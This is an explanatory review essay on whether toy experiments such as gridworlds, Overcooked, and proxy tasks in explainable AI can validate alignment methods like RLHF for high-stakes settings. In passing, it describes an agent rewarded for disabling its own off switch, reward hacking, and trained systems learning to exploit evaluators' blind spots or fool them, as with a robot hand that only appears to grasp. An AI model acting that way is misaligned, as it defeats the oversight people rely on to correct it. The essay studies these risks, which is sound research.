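# Can toy human-subject tasks validate alignment methods meant for high-stakes settings?

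## What toy tasks are and what validating a method with them would require

In research on how people work with AI systems, a toy task is a short, simplified task that researchers build themselves, with known rules and usually a known right answer. One example is the cooking game Overcooked, in which a person and an AI agent have to coordinate in a small on-screen kitchen. Jha and colleagues used it to compare two ways of training an agent to cooperate with strangers. One agent practised with a noisy copy of itself, and the other played only with itself but across millions of automatically generated layouts. *NiceWebRL* (Carvalho, Goddla and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent trained with the noisy copy succeeded in more rounds with human partners, but that people rated the agent trained on many layouts higher and found it more adaptive and human-like.

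Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people want of them, relies on many experiments with toy tasks. Students or paid online workers correct an agent moving on a grid, compare two of its routes, or judge whether its answer to a quiz question is right. The methods being tested are meant for settings such as medicine, courts, and important software, where mistakes have serious consequences and often nobody knows the right answer. Researchers need to test whether results from toy tasks hold in those settings, and they have only sometimes done so.

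### Why researchers build small worlds

Toy tasks appeal to researchers mainly because they offer control. The researcher writes the reward function, a rule that scores states or actions by how desirable they are, and can therefore grade every choice a person or program makes. A gridworld, for example, is a board of squares on which an agent moves step by step, collecting rewards and avoiding penalties. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a suite of them built at the AI company DeepMind, none larger than ten squares by ten. The agent earns 50 points for reaching its goal and loses one point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

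On one of these boards, the way to the goal runs through a square that switches the agent off half the time, leaving it stuck and losing points until the episode ends. A button away from the direct path disables the switch. Suppose the direct route takes ten steps and the detour adds five. Going straight yields either 40 points or −100 with equal probability, an average of −30, while pressing the button first guarantees 35. The reward function therefore rewards the agent for disabling its own off switch. Leike and colleagues also keep a second score, the performance function, which the agent never sees. It measures what the designers want, which in this case is for the agent to leave the button alone. Comparing the two scores shows where the written reward differs from what the designers want. Outside the board, they point out, the performance function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour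 the designer wants, and even the designer has no access to it.

A bandit task is even simpler. The participant repeatedly chooses among fixed options, each with an uncertain reward. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A participant might face two buttons, one that gives a point 70 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, and have to find out which is which by pressing them.

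Toy tasks also make it easy to assign participants randomly to different versions of a task, so that a difference in results comes from the version and not from the kind of person who chose it. They are cheap to run. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) recruited 905 people online to decide, for 63 tasks each, whether a human or an AI worker should do the job. At $12 an hour for 15 to 20 minutes, their pay came to roughly $3,000. Toy tasks are also easy to repeat, since anyone can download the same boards. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on text versions of the 2017 gridworlds, in a form meant to keep the models from recognizing them.

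Leike and colleagues left some problems out of their suite. Two of these, reward learning and scalable oversight (methods that help people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves), were harder to express as gridworlds. Both require a human to supply the judgement.

### From preference labels to a trained system

When nobody can write the reward function down, researchers try to learn it from people. The best-known way of doing so is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training an AI system to score well on a reward model fitted to people's judgments. The reward model is itself a learned model, one that predicts human approval. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a process that, in its commonest form, runs like this:

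1. The system produces two answers to the same request, or two stretches of behaviour in the same environment.
2. A person picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label.
3. The reward model fits scores to many such labels, so that it can predict which of two new answers people would pick.
4. Training adjusts the system until its answers score highly on the reward model. People may then label fresh pairs, and the loop starts again.

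Fitting the scores requires a rule that links them to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Here u(A) and u(B) are the scores of the two answers. If u(A) is 2 and u(B) is 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons out of 100. Equal scores give 50 wins out of 100, and a gap of 3 gives about 95. To fit the scores, the computer searches for the ones that make the collected labels most probable. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because the formula depends only on the gap.

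The formula makes a strong assumption that mistakes are noise that fades as the gap between two answers grows. If someone reliably picks the worse answer because it sounds more confident, the fitted scores will reflect that error as though it were a preference. It is also unclear what the scores estimate. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a true reward function may not exist where output depends on taste and taste is inconsistent.

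### Three claims a toy study can support

The most modest claim is that a human behaviour exists. For example, the Overcooked experiment is enough to establish that people sometimes prefer an AI partner that wins less often. Establishing this takes a sound comparison and enough participants, but not a realistic task.

A toy study can also show that a method's assumption is false. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if A beats B in 73 percent of comparisons and B beats C in 73 percent, the scores in each pair differ by about 1. The scores of A and C must then differ by about 2, so A should beat C in 88 percent. If people pick A over C only 60 percent of the time, no set of scores can reproduce all three figures. Anyone defending the assumption would then have to explain why people would conform to it in a harder setting when they don't in an easy one. Leike and colleagues make a similar argument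 about algorithms, regarding their boards as "minimal safety checks" because a program that behaves unsafely there is unlikely to behave safely somewhere more complicated. A defender could reply that the toy task may have removed cues people normally use, which would make the failure an artefact of the task, or that a false assumption can still be close enough to the truth for the method to be useful.

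One failure is enough for a counterexample, but the claim that a method will work in use covers people, tasks and AI systems that were absent from the experiment, and everything that could go wrong with them. Passing a minimal check is therefore weak evidence for that claim. The method also has to improve an outcome people care about by enough to justify its cost, and keep doing so after the novelty wears off. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers state the population, task, AI access condition, comparison and study period in any claim of effect, and treat a single study as evidence about one configuration. By that standard, an experiment in which people gave better feedback in a gridworld supports a claim about that gridworld, not the broader claim that the interface improves feedback.

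### Ecological and external validity

External validity concerns whether a finding holds for other people, tasks, settings and outcome measures. Definitions vary in strictness. *External Validity* (2015) compares two. Campbell and Stanley (1963) asked to what populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect generalizes, while Manski (2007) required the outcomes in the experiment to have the same distribution as those in an actual programme. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) separates populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. In AI research, the "treatment" includes the AI system, which the developer may replace a few months after the experiment.

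Ecological validity is how closely a study's task and setting resemble the situation its conclusion is about. This resemblance doesn't guarantee that a result will generalize, and a result can sometimes generalize without it. A study of radiologists using their usual software in their own hospital closely resembles its target situation, but its result may still fail in a hospital with different software. A game with coloured buttons resembles no workplace, but a habit found in people playing it could appear in every workplace.

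That is the modern sense of ecological validity, and psychologists have argued about it for decades. Egon Brunswik, who coined the term, meant the correlation between a cue a person can perceive and a fact the person is trying to judge. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* gives the example of guessing a stranger's age, where the ecological validity of grey hair, say, would be how closely it correlates with age. Brunswik used a separate term, representative design, for the principle that experimenters should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. *Keep it real* takes up his charge that psychologists apply a double standard, recruiting participants in order to generalize to a population but picking their tasks by hand.

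Later writers conflated the two ideas, as Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) recount in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*. Ulric Neisser used "ecological validity" to warn that an artificial experiment may differ from everyday life in crucial ways. Urie Bronfenbrenner used it to ask whether the setting, as participants experience it, has the properties the investigator supposes. On that view, a strange laboratory room is a good place to study how children react to strange rooms. Kenneth Hammond objected that "the real world" has no definition, so researchers cannot generalize to it. Holleman and colleagues agree and want researchers to name the situation they mean. This advice matters for AI because "high-stakes use" covers both a judge reading a risk score and a programmer deciding whether to accept a code change.

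### Existence, ranking and size

A finding transfers if it also holds in another setting. Whether it transfers can depend on whether it concerns the existence of an effect, the size of the effect or the ranking of methods.

Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, argue that most laboratory studies in economics are meant to establish only the direction of an effect. They start from a general formula, Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ), where Y is the outcome, X₁ is what the experimenter varies and the other terms are everything else that matters. For the direction to carry over, Y must move consistently one way as X₁ rises, and changes in the other factors must not reverse it. For the size to carry over, the effect of X₁ must be linear and separable from all the other factors, so that each extra unit adds the same amount in the laboratory and in the clinic. These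 conditions for size are demanding for any human behaviour. Egami and Hartman draw a similar distinction, which *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) summarizes as sign generalization versus effect generalization.

People who build AI systems often need to know which of two methods is better. Suppose people judging alone get 60 percent of cases right both in the laboratory and in use. In the laboratory, method A raises this to 75 percent and method B to 70. In use, A raises it to 62 percent and B to 66. Both methods still help, but the effects are smaller and the ranking reverses. The ranking can change because leaving the laboratory may shrink one method's effect more than the other's. A ranking can also depend on the measure used, even within the laboratory. In Overcooked, success rates favoured one agent and human ratings favoured the other.

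### What differs between the laboratory and high-stakes use

Participants in toy tasks differ from the people who work in high-stakes settings. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people accept AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or online workers, and 45 percent set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Professionals have knowledge that might help them catch an error, but also routines and time pressure that might let one through, so it is hard to predict whether they would catch more errors or fewer. Researchers now also have to consider whether participants are human. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* used a hidden checkbox to discourage AI agents from taking part.

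Real incentives are hard to imitate in an experiment. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) examined 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI help. Fifty-two mentioned a bonus, and researchers often presented bonuses as a way to make the experiment more realistic. In one study, participants earned five cents for a correct final prediction and lost two for a wrong one. Only 12 of the 97 papers discussed how the incentives affected the results. The few experiments that varied the payment had mixed results. One found that rewards affected overreliance on the AI, while another found that the amount at stake made no difference to lay people's trust in a model, at least over the small range it tried. Sometimes participants are only told what the stakes are. The 905 participants who allocated tasks between human and AI workers, for example, saw each task labeled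 as low, medium or high stakes.

Laboratory tasks have an answer key that is usually unavailable in high-stakes settings. Researchers can use the key to count every mistake a participant misses and to tell participants how they are doing. If an overseer approves bad work without such a key, no one may ever find out.

In toy tasks, the experimenter often sets the AI's error rate. Seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the AI instead of using a real one. A researcher with only 20 minutes per participant needs the AI to make frequent errors. If six answers in 20 are wrong, the participant sees an error every few minutes and has good reason to stay alert. Someone supervising a system that errs once in 500 cases can go weeks without seeing one, and so has reason to stop checking. A short task also can't show how trust, boredom and skill change over months of use,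 and Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time.

For alignment, the most important difference is probably how hard the system is optimized against the feedback. In many experiments the AI's answers are fixed in advance, so its errors haven't been shaped by what participants fail to notice, whereas RLHF trains the system on the same judgments that are meant to keep it in check. Kaufmann and colleagues describe reward hacking, in which an agent exploits loopholes in its reward, for example by quitting a game early to avoid losing points. They also list as an open worry that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgement. Suppose reviewers in an experiment catch 90 percent of mistakes. If their approval becomes the training signal, training penalizes the kinds of mistake they catch and rewards the kinds they miss, so the remaining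 mistakes will increasingly be ones they miss. The 90 percent rate measured before training may therefore be far too high for the trained system.

### How the nine cases compare

Each of the nine cases below pairs a toy finding relevant to alignment methods for high-stakes settings, about how people teach, correct or oversee AI systems, with the most realistic or largest-scale evidence on the same question. At best, this evidence is a deployment-scale study, which examines a system in real use, with its ordinary users and consequences, usually over many thousands of interactions. For some cases, nothing close to that exists.

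Researchers designed few of these pairs as matched comparisons. The laboratory study and its realistic counterpart tend to differ in people, task, AI system and outcome measure, so a disagreement between them shows that something failed to transfer but not which difference was responsible. The nine pairs are also not a random sample, because realistic evidence tends to exist where a company or public agency already had the data. Counting the successes among them would therefore be a poor way to estimate how often toy results transfer in general.

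## Predicting an AI's answer compared with deciding with its help

One way to oversee an AI system is to have it give reasons for its answers, so that a person can reject answers that rest on bad reasons. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops such explanations, need to test which ones help. In a popular test called forward simulation, a participant sees an input and an explanation, then predicts the AI's answer. The test needs no experts, and researchers can score each prediction by comparing it with the AI's actual answer. But few people outside a laboratory ever have to guess an AI's answer. Forward simulation is a proxy task, a substitute for the task that matters, making good decisions with the AI's help.

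### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations into three levels. In an application-grounded test, domain experts do all or part of their real task, as when doctors diagnose patients with the system's help. In a human-grounded test, people who may have no expertise do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Forward simulation is a human-grounded test. A functionally grounded test involves no people and uses a formal measure, such as how few features a model relies on.

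Doshi-Velez and Kim left open what a simplified task must preserve for its results to hold in the real one. They imagined a large table of people's performance, with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, that researchers could use to learn which tasks resemble each other. Each cell would require an experiment in a real application, so the table would be expensive to fill. Five years later, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, noted that researchers had still not made the link between proxy tasks and real applications very explicit.

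### The same plates of food, two different tasks

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested that link by changing the task and keeping almost everything else the same. Both online experiments used 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered with 75 percent accuracy, always making its six errors at the same points in the sequence.

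The AI explained itself in two styles, and participants saw 12 plates with each. Example-based explanations, which the paper calls inductive, showed four other plates that the AI considered similar and left the participant to work out what they had in common. Rule-based explanations, which it calls deductive, listed the ingredients the AI had recognized as the main nutrients. Either style could reveal a mistake. One list named avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets. In another case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the example photographs revealed the error.

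In the proxy task, participants saw the plate's true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. The analysis covered 183 people. In the decision task (the paper's "actual task"), participants answered the question about fat themselves. Of the 102 people analysed, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no AI.

| | Proxy task: examples | Proxy task: rules | Decision task: examples | Decision task: rules |
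|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred this style | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct responses when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People trusted and preferred the example-based AI when they were predicting its answers, but the rule-based AI when they were making the decisions themselves. Yet in the decision task, they overruled the AI's mistakes more often when it gave examples. Each participant saw three errors per style and, on average, caught about 1.9 with examples and 1.4 with rules.

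The result is less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. The reversal was in what people said about the two explanation styles, while accuracy on the proxy task was tied, with 64 percent correct predictions for each. A researcher relying on that accuracy would not have learned which style helps people catch errors. One relying on the proxy task's trust ratings would have correctly chosen examples, though possibly by luck. The proxy scores are also hard to interpret as a measure of understanding. Participants knew the true fat content and the AI was right three times in four, so anyone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have scored about 75 percent.

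Explanations improved decisions overall. People were right 46 percent of the time without the AI, 68 percent with its recommendation, and 74 percent with both a recommendation and an explanation. But they would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation.

It's also unclear whether examples are the better choice, even for plates of food. When the AI was right, participants were right 78 percent of the time with examples and 81 percent with rules, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the difference is real, the ranking would depend on the AI's error rate, which the researchers chose. Examples come out slightly ahead, at about 74 percent to 73, when the AI errs in a quarter of cases. Rules would lead by 79 to 77 if the AI erred in 5 percent of cases and people treated each recommendation as they did in the experiment.

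### Whether attention explains the reversal

Buçinca and colleagues think the proxy task changed people's judgements because they had to study the AI's explanation to predict its answer. Someone judging a plate of food can accept the AI's recommendation after only a glance, and people tend to avoid mental effort when they can. Participants in the proxy task rated the rule-based explanations as more demanding, which may be why they liked them less. The researchers suspect that people in the decision task deferred to the AI instead of checking the ingredient lists, and perhaps also took the more demanding explanations as a sign of competence.

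A small follow-up gives this account some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud, and eight preferred examples, as people had in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that having to talk about the explanations made participants attend to them. However, some of these participants accepted more of the AI's errors with examples, the opposite of the online result, and this group also differed from online workers in other ways. The researchers inferred attention from these patterns and did not measure it. The two online experiments also differed in more than attention, since only the proxy task revealed the true fat content.

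The basic findings are probably not a fluke, because the team repeated both experiments with nearly the same setup and got the same main results. No independent group appears to have repeated both.

The closest thing to an independent check is an earlier and much larger study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In its four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. In the first experiment, each participant guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price, so the same people did a proxy task and a decision task within a minute or so. A transparent model with only two features was the easiest to predict, but people did not follow it any more closely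 when doing so would have helped. People who could see a model's weights were also worse at correcting it when it badly overpriced two unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

This result is better evidence against forward simulation than the plates of food, because participants got better at prediction but not at deciding. It also complicates the explanation based on attention, since these participants had to engage with the model before every decision and transparency still hurt them. The weights probably drew their attention away from the apartment. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note pointing out the unusual layouts, the disadvantage of the transparent models almost disappeared. So what people focus on may matter, as well as how much attention they give.

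### The decision task was still a toy task

Buçinca and colleagues class their decision task as application-grounded because a nutrition aid is meant for ordinary people, who need not be experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for domain experts and a real application, and by that stricter definition both tasks were human-grounded. The decision task took ten minutes on average, three minutes longer than the proxy task, and paid five dollars. Nobody's diet or health depended on the answers. The study therefore compares one toy task with a slightly more realistic one. If people's preferences reverse after so small a change in realism, there is little reason to expect them to hold in a hospital, where the difference is much larger. But the comparison doesn't show which explanations would work there.

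Other laboratory studies have found conflicting results on whether examples help people catch errors. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people think aloud while predicting incomes and classifying biographies. Examples reduced overreliance (accepting wrong advice) compared with explanations that scored each feature's importance. The examples also showed the correct answers for similar past cases, so participants could see where the AI had gone wrong before. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues found the reverse in two larger experiments, with 659 people reading handwritten digits and 665 judging the sentiment of reviews. Example-based explanations were the most persuasive style in both, even when the AI was wrong. Three studies of example-based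 explanations in Raees and Papangelis's review found no effect on whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

These experiments differ in their examples, tasks and comparison groups, and any of these differences could explain why their results disagree. Whatever the cause, someone choosing an interface cannot assume that a ranking of explanation styles from one laboratory decision task will hold in another, let alone in a workplace.

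### Professionals with real cases

The most realistic evidence on explanations here comes from fraud detection. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) describes an experiment in which professional analysts reviewed an online retailer's payment transactions with and without a risk score from the model the retailer was using. The analysts were faster but less accurate with the score, and adding explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy.

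Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, brought back the same three analysts and removed several simplifications from the earlier experiment. They lowered the share of fraudulent transactions from half to 15 percent, the rate in the cases the analysts actually review. They also let the analysts pass a suspicious case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers then estimated the revenue lost to mistakes instead of counting correct answers. Letting a $100 fraud through counted as a $300 loss, while blocking an honest $100 purchase counted as an $80 loss.

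With these changes, explanations no longer helped. The risk score alone cut the average decision time from 79 seconds to 51 and raised accuracy from 77 percent to 82. Explanations from three widely used methods, each listing the six details that had most influenced the score, did not measurably improve accuracy or revenue, and they made the analysts slower. Explanations built from randomly chosen details did about as well as the real ones.

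The gap between confidence and performance reappeared. Analysts said they were sure of 24 percent of their decisions with the score alone and 36 percent with explanations from LIME, one of the three explanation methods. Estimated losses were also highest with LIME, at 11.6 percent of possible revenue compared with 8.9 percent with the score alone, though that difference could be due to chance. Practice might explain some of the rise in confidence, since every analyst went through the conditions in the same order, but it can't easily explain all of it, because confidence fell again with the random explanations at the end.

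The study had only three analysts, and they were reviewing past transactions, so no money was at stake. Amarasinghe and colleagues also didn't compare examples with rules. They didn't run a forward simulation task either, so their study cannot show whether a proxy task would have predicted the result. It does show that even an experiment with professionals and real data can mislead when the mix of cases and the scoring are wrong.

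Explanations sometimes help professionals. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to sick and healthy patients, was 83.8 percent with explanations and 79.1 percent without. Both groups detected 90.4 percent of disease, so the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms. *Proto-Caps* reports a less encouraging test of six radiologists diagnosing lung nodules. They described the explanations as useful guidance, but the explanations raised accuracy only when the model was right and tended to make a wrong diagnosis more likely when the model was wrong.

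### What ratings and predictions can still measure

Trust ratings are still the field's usual measure. Of the 90 studies in the meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), 60 measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice. But following advice is useful only when the advice is right, and as Raees and Papangelis point out, a person may trust a system simply because it agrees with them. Confidence doesn't reliably track accuracy either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37 percent to 50 percent. When an explanation was added, accuracy was 49 percent, although participants had grown more confident.

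Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend forward simulation more carefully in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They accept that it may not predict how well people decide, but treat it as a minimum requirement because an explanation that can't help people predict the AI in a simple setting is unlikely to help them in practice. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify a curve, with a highlight marking the part that supposedly mattered. Predictions were 69 percent correct when the highlight was in exactly the right place, against 50 percent for guessing, but only 54 percent correct when it overlapped the right place by 70 percent. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

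Amarasinghe and colleagues doubt that people need to be able to predict an AI to decide well with its help. They have a point, since a fraud analyst could use an explanation to find a suspicious address without knowing what score the model will give. The minimum-requirement argument is strongest where the overseer's job is to anticipate the AI, for example when deciding which cases to leave to it unsupervised. Even there, a correct prediction may not reflect understanding. When Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern the simulated AI was using, some who had predicted it accurately described the wrong one.

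Researchers have since also begun to replace people in the proxy task with language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both human participants and language models to predict another model's answers from its explanations. Language models make the test much cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can bypass the explanation, and a correct prediction made that way is no evidence that the explanation helped. Testing with language models also can't show whether a person making a decision would read the explanation.

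## A gridworld test of feedback based on mistaken beliefs

When people's judgments are used to train an AI, their misunderstandings can affect what it learns. Most methods for learning a reward function from people assume that a person's beliefs about the environment's dynamics (what happens after each action) match the AI's model. If they do match, the person's preference for one route over another shows what they want, apart from some noise.

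### How a false belief becomes a preference

Suppose an agent loses one point per step, gains 10 for reaching a cookie and loses 100 for falling into a hole. A five-step shortcut runs along a cliff edge, and a detour takes nine steps. On firm ground, the shortcut yields 5 points and the detour 1. Someone who wrongly believes there is a one-in-three chance of slipping at the edge will value the shortcut at about −31 and choose the detour. A learner that assumes this person knows the ground is firm will attribute the choice to a preference, such as disliking squares near edges or liking long walks. An agent trained on the inferred reward will avoid harmless edges.

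The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the ground is icy but the person thinks it is firm, they will approve the shortcut, and the learner may conclude that the person hardly minds falls.

Researchers proposed remedies for this problem years ago. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) simulated a gridworld user with a scrambled idea of what each control did. A standard method could not recover the user's reward function until the researchers estimated the user's mistaken beliefs about the controls and built them in. In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (2020), Gong and Zhang ran a user study in which a robot's appearance misled people about it. Their method recovered people's true preferences, which earlier methods could have misread completely.

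### Elfie and the cliff edge

Such work mostly assumed that beliefs about dynamics shape people's feedback on sequences of actions. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this with 211 participants, who helped an elf named Elfie plan routes to a cookie on 6-by-12 grids in which 12 to 25 squares were holes.

Participants first saw pictures of dry grass and of ice, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two landscapes. To provide a baseline, participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the cliff edge and on one well away from it, and drew some routes of their own. A message then announced new information, again assigned at random. One version told people to relax because the ground was stable and "cliff edges are completely safe." The other warned that the tiles were extremely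 slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Participants rated the risk again and then gave feedback in three games:

- In the comparison game, they picked one of two routes, one planned for stable ground and the other for slippery ground.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- In the intervention game, they placed up to five obstacles, each of which forced Elfie to replan from that point.

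The researchers scored feedback by its distance from routes planned for each kind of ground:

score = (distance from stable-ground routes + 125 − distance from slippery-ground routes) / 2

The figure 125 is the distance between a straight path and one that follows the edge of the map. A higher score means more cautious feedback. The researchers then estimated how much of the message's effect on these scores came from changing perceived risk. They calculated this indirect effect by multiplying the message's effect on perceived risk by the change in feedback per unit of perceived risk. Effects below are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary.

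| | People assigned grass | People assigned ice |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the "stable" message on perceived risk | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in caution per unit of perceived risk | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect of the message on caution | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Remaining effect of the message on caution | −0.475 | −0.662 |

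People who read that the ground was stable thought the edge was less risky than people who read that it was slippery, and those who thought it less risky gave feedback that kept Elfie closer to the edge. If scores follow a bell curve, an indirect effect of −0.593 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 28th percentile for caution, and an effect of −0.327 would move them to about the 37th. Both intervals exclude zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either effect, but the difference between grass and ice could easily be due to chance.

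The researchers also found no reliable difference between the three kinds of feedback. They conclude that switching from one kind to another, for example from comparisons to corrections, would not remove the problem. That seems likely, although the study had only about a hundred people in each landscape and could have missed a modest difference.

### What the experiment leaves open

Because the researchers randomized the message, they can be confident that it changed both perceived risk and feedback. They did not randomize belief, so the evidence that belief affected feedback is weaker. For example, people who read the message carefully might both rate the risk as it implied and play as it implied, which would make the effect of belief look stronger than it is.

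Perceived risk also accounts for only part of the message's effect, a little over half for grass and a third for ice. One rating on a five-point scale may have measured belief poorly. Some participants may also have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Shaheen and colleagues say they tried to prevent this by describing the ground without telling participants which route to choose. That helps, but the warning began with "BE CAREFUL!", which is close to advice.

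The participants were also unusually alike. About 97 percent were affiliated with Arizona State University, 81 percent were undergraduates, and the average age was 20. The effect would probably still appear in a more varied group, since older people have no obvious reason to ignore a warning about ice. But its size might differ, especially among professionals who know an environment well.

The size of the effect also depends on how drastic the messages were. Few people who rate real AI systems will have just read that a danger is either extreme or absent. The researchers acknowledge that real misconceptions may be subtler and that real environments are less intuitive than a grid. They expect the result to carry over, but leave the evidence to future work.

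Elfie never moved on these maps because the researchers wanted to keep participants' beliefs from changing as they watched. In practice, though, people often see what an agent does and can learn from it. Shaheen and colleagues reply that watching may not be enough to correct a mistaken belief, since someone who fears the edge may never let the agent near it and so never find out that it is safe. They also cite research on risk suggesting that beliefs often resist contrary evidence. Both replies are plausible, but the experiment did not test either one.

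Strictly speaking, nobody in the experiment held a false belief, because there was no real ground for the messages to describe wrongly. Participants responded sensibly to what they read. The finding is that people's feedback depends on what they believe, and harm arises only when a learner assumes they believe something else.

Shaheen and colleagues did not train a reward model, so they cannot say how much harm would follow. Theory allows for anything from a little to a lot. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But their proof relies on a contrived person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data. Under a further condition, they proved a reassuring limit:

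average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The model's error is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The constant c is larger when behaviour gives clearer evidence about the reward. Roughly, the condition is that once an action becomes less attractive as some part of the reward grows, further growth in that part never makes the action more attractive. For instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found that the condition can fail even in a simple navigation problem, but in their experiments small modelling errors did not lead to large reward errors. Those experiments used demonstrations, in which people act for themselves, so they don't show what happens with comparisons or corrections.

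### Beliefs about what the agent can do

People can also misjudge a driver's skill even when they understand the road. A fast route along a cliff is a good choice for a skilled driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether beliefs about a driver's skill affect preference labels. Some online participants first watched a simulated self-driving car obey the law and overtake safely. Others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more careful one, both legal.

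People who had seen the crash chose the careful drive more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If there were no ties, a randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than a randomly chosen person from the good-driving group about 65 times in 100. The control group did not differ measurably from either of the other groups.

This is weaker evidence than the Elfie experiment. The researchers recruited 259 people but excluded 121, mostly for failing attention checks. They used only answers in which participants said they were extremely confident. A crash video could affect people's confidence as well as their preferences, so this filter might have distorted the comparison. The video might also have made people more cautious in general without changing what they believed about this car. But the driving clips were more lifelike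 than a grid, and the videos were a gentler intervention than a written warning.

Dandekar and colleagues trained agents on labels that reflected mistaken beliefs about how often the agent moved at random, although a program generated the labels. The agents crossed a seven-by-seven gridworld with cliffs and made random moves at a fixed rate. When the agent never moved at random, labels based on the correct belief led to an average return of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for labels that assumed random moves half the time. But when the agent moved at random 10 percent of the time, labels that assumed it never did led to a higher average return (3.1) than labels based on the true rate (1.5).

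They recommend telling labelers about an agent's limitations or regularly showing them its current behaviour. But in their theory, the relevant belief is about what the agent will be like after training, which labelers have to predict.

### Evaluators who misjudge what an AI has done

There is more evidence about another kind of mistake, in which evaluators are wrong about what the AI did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but evaluators approved it because it looked like a grasp. Lang and Forré propose interpreting such feedback as a judgment of the behaviour the evaluator believed they saw. This would require a good model of the evaluator's beliefs, and the paper is theoretical.

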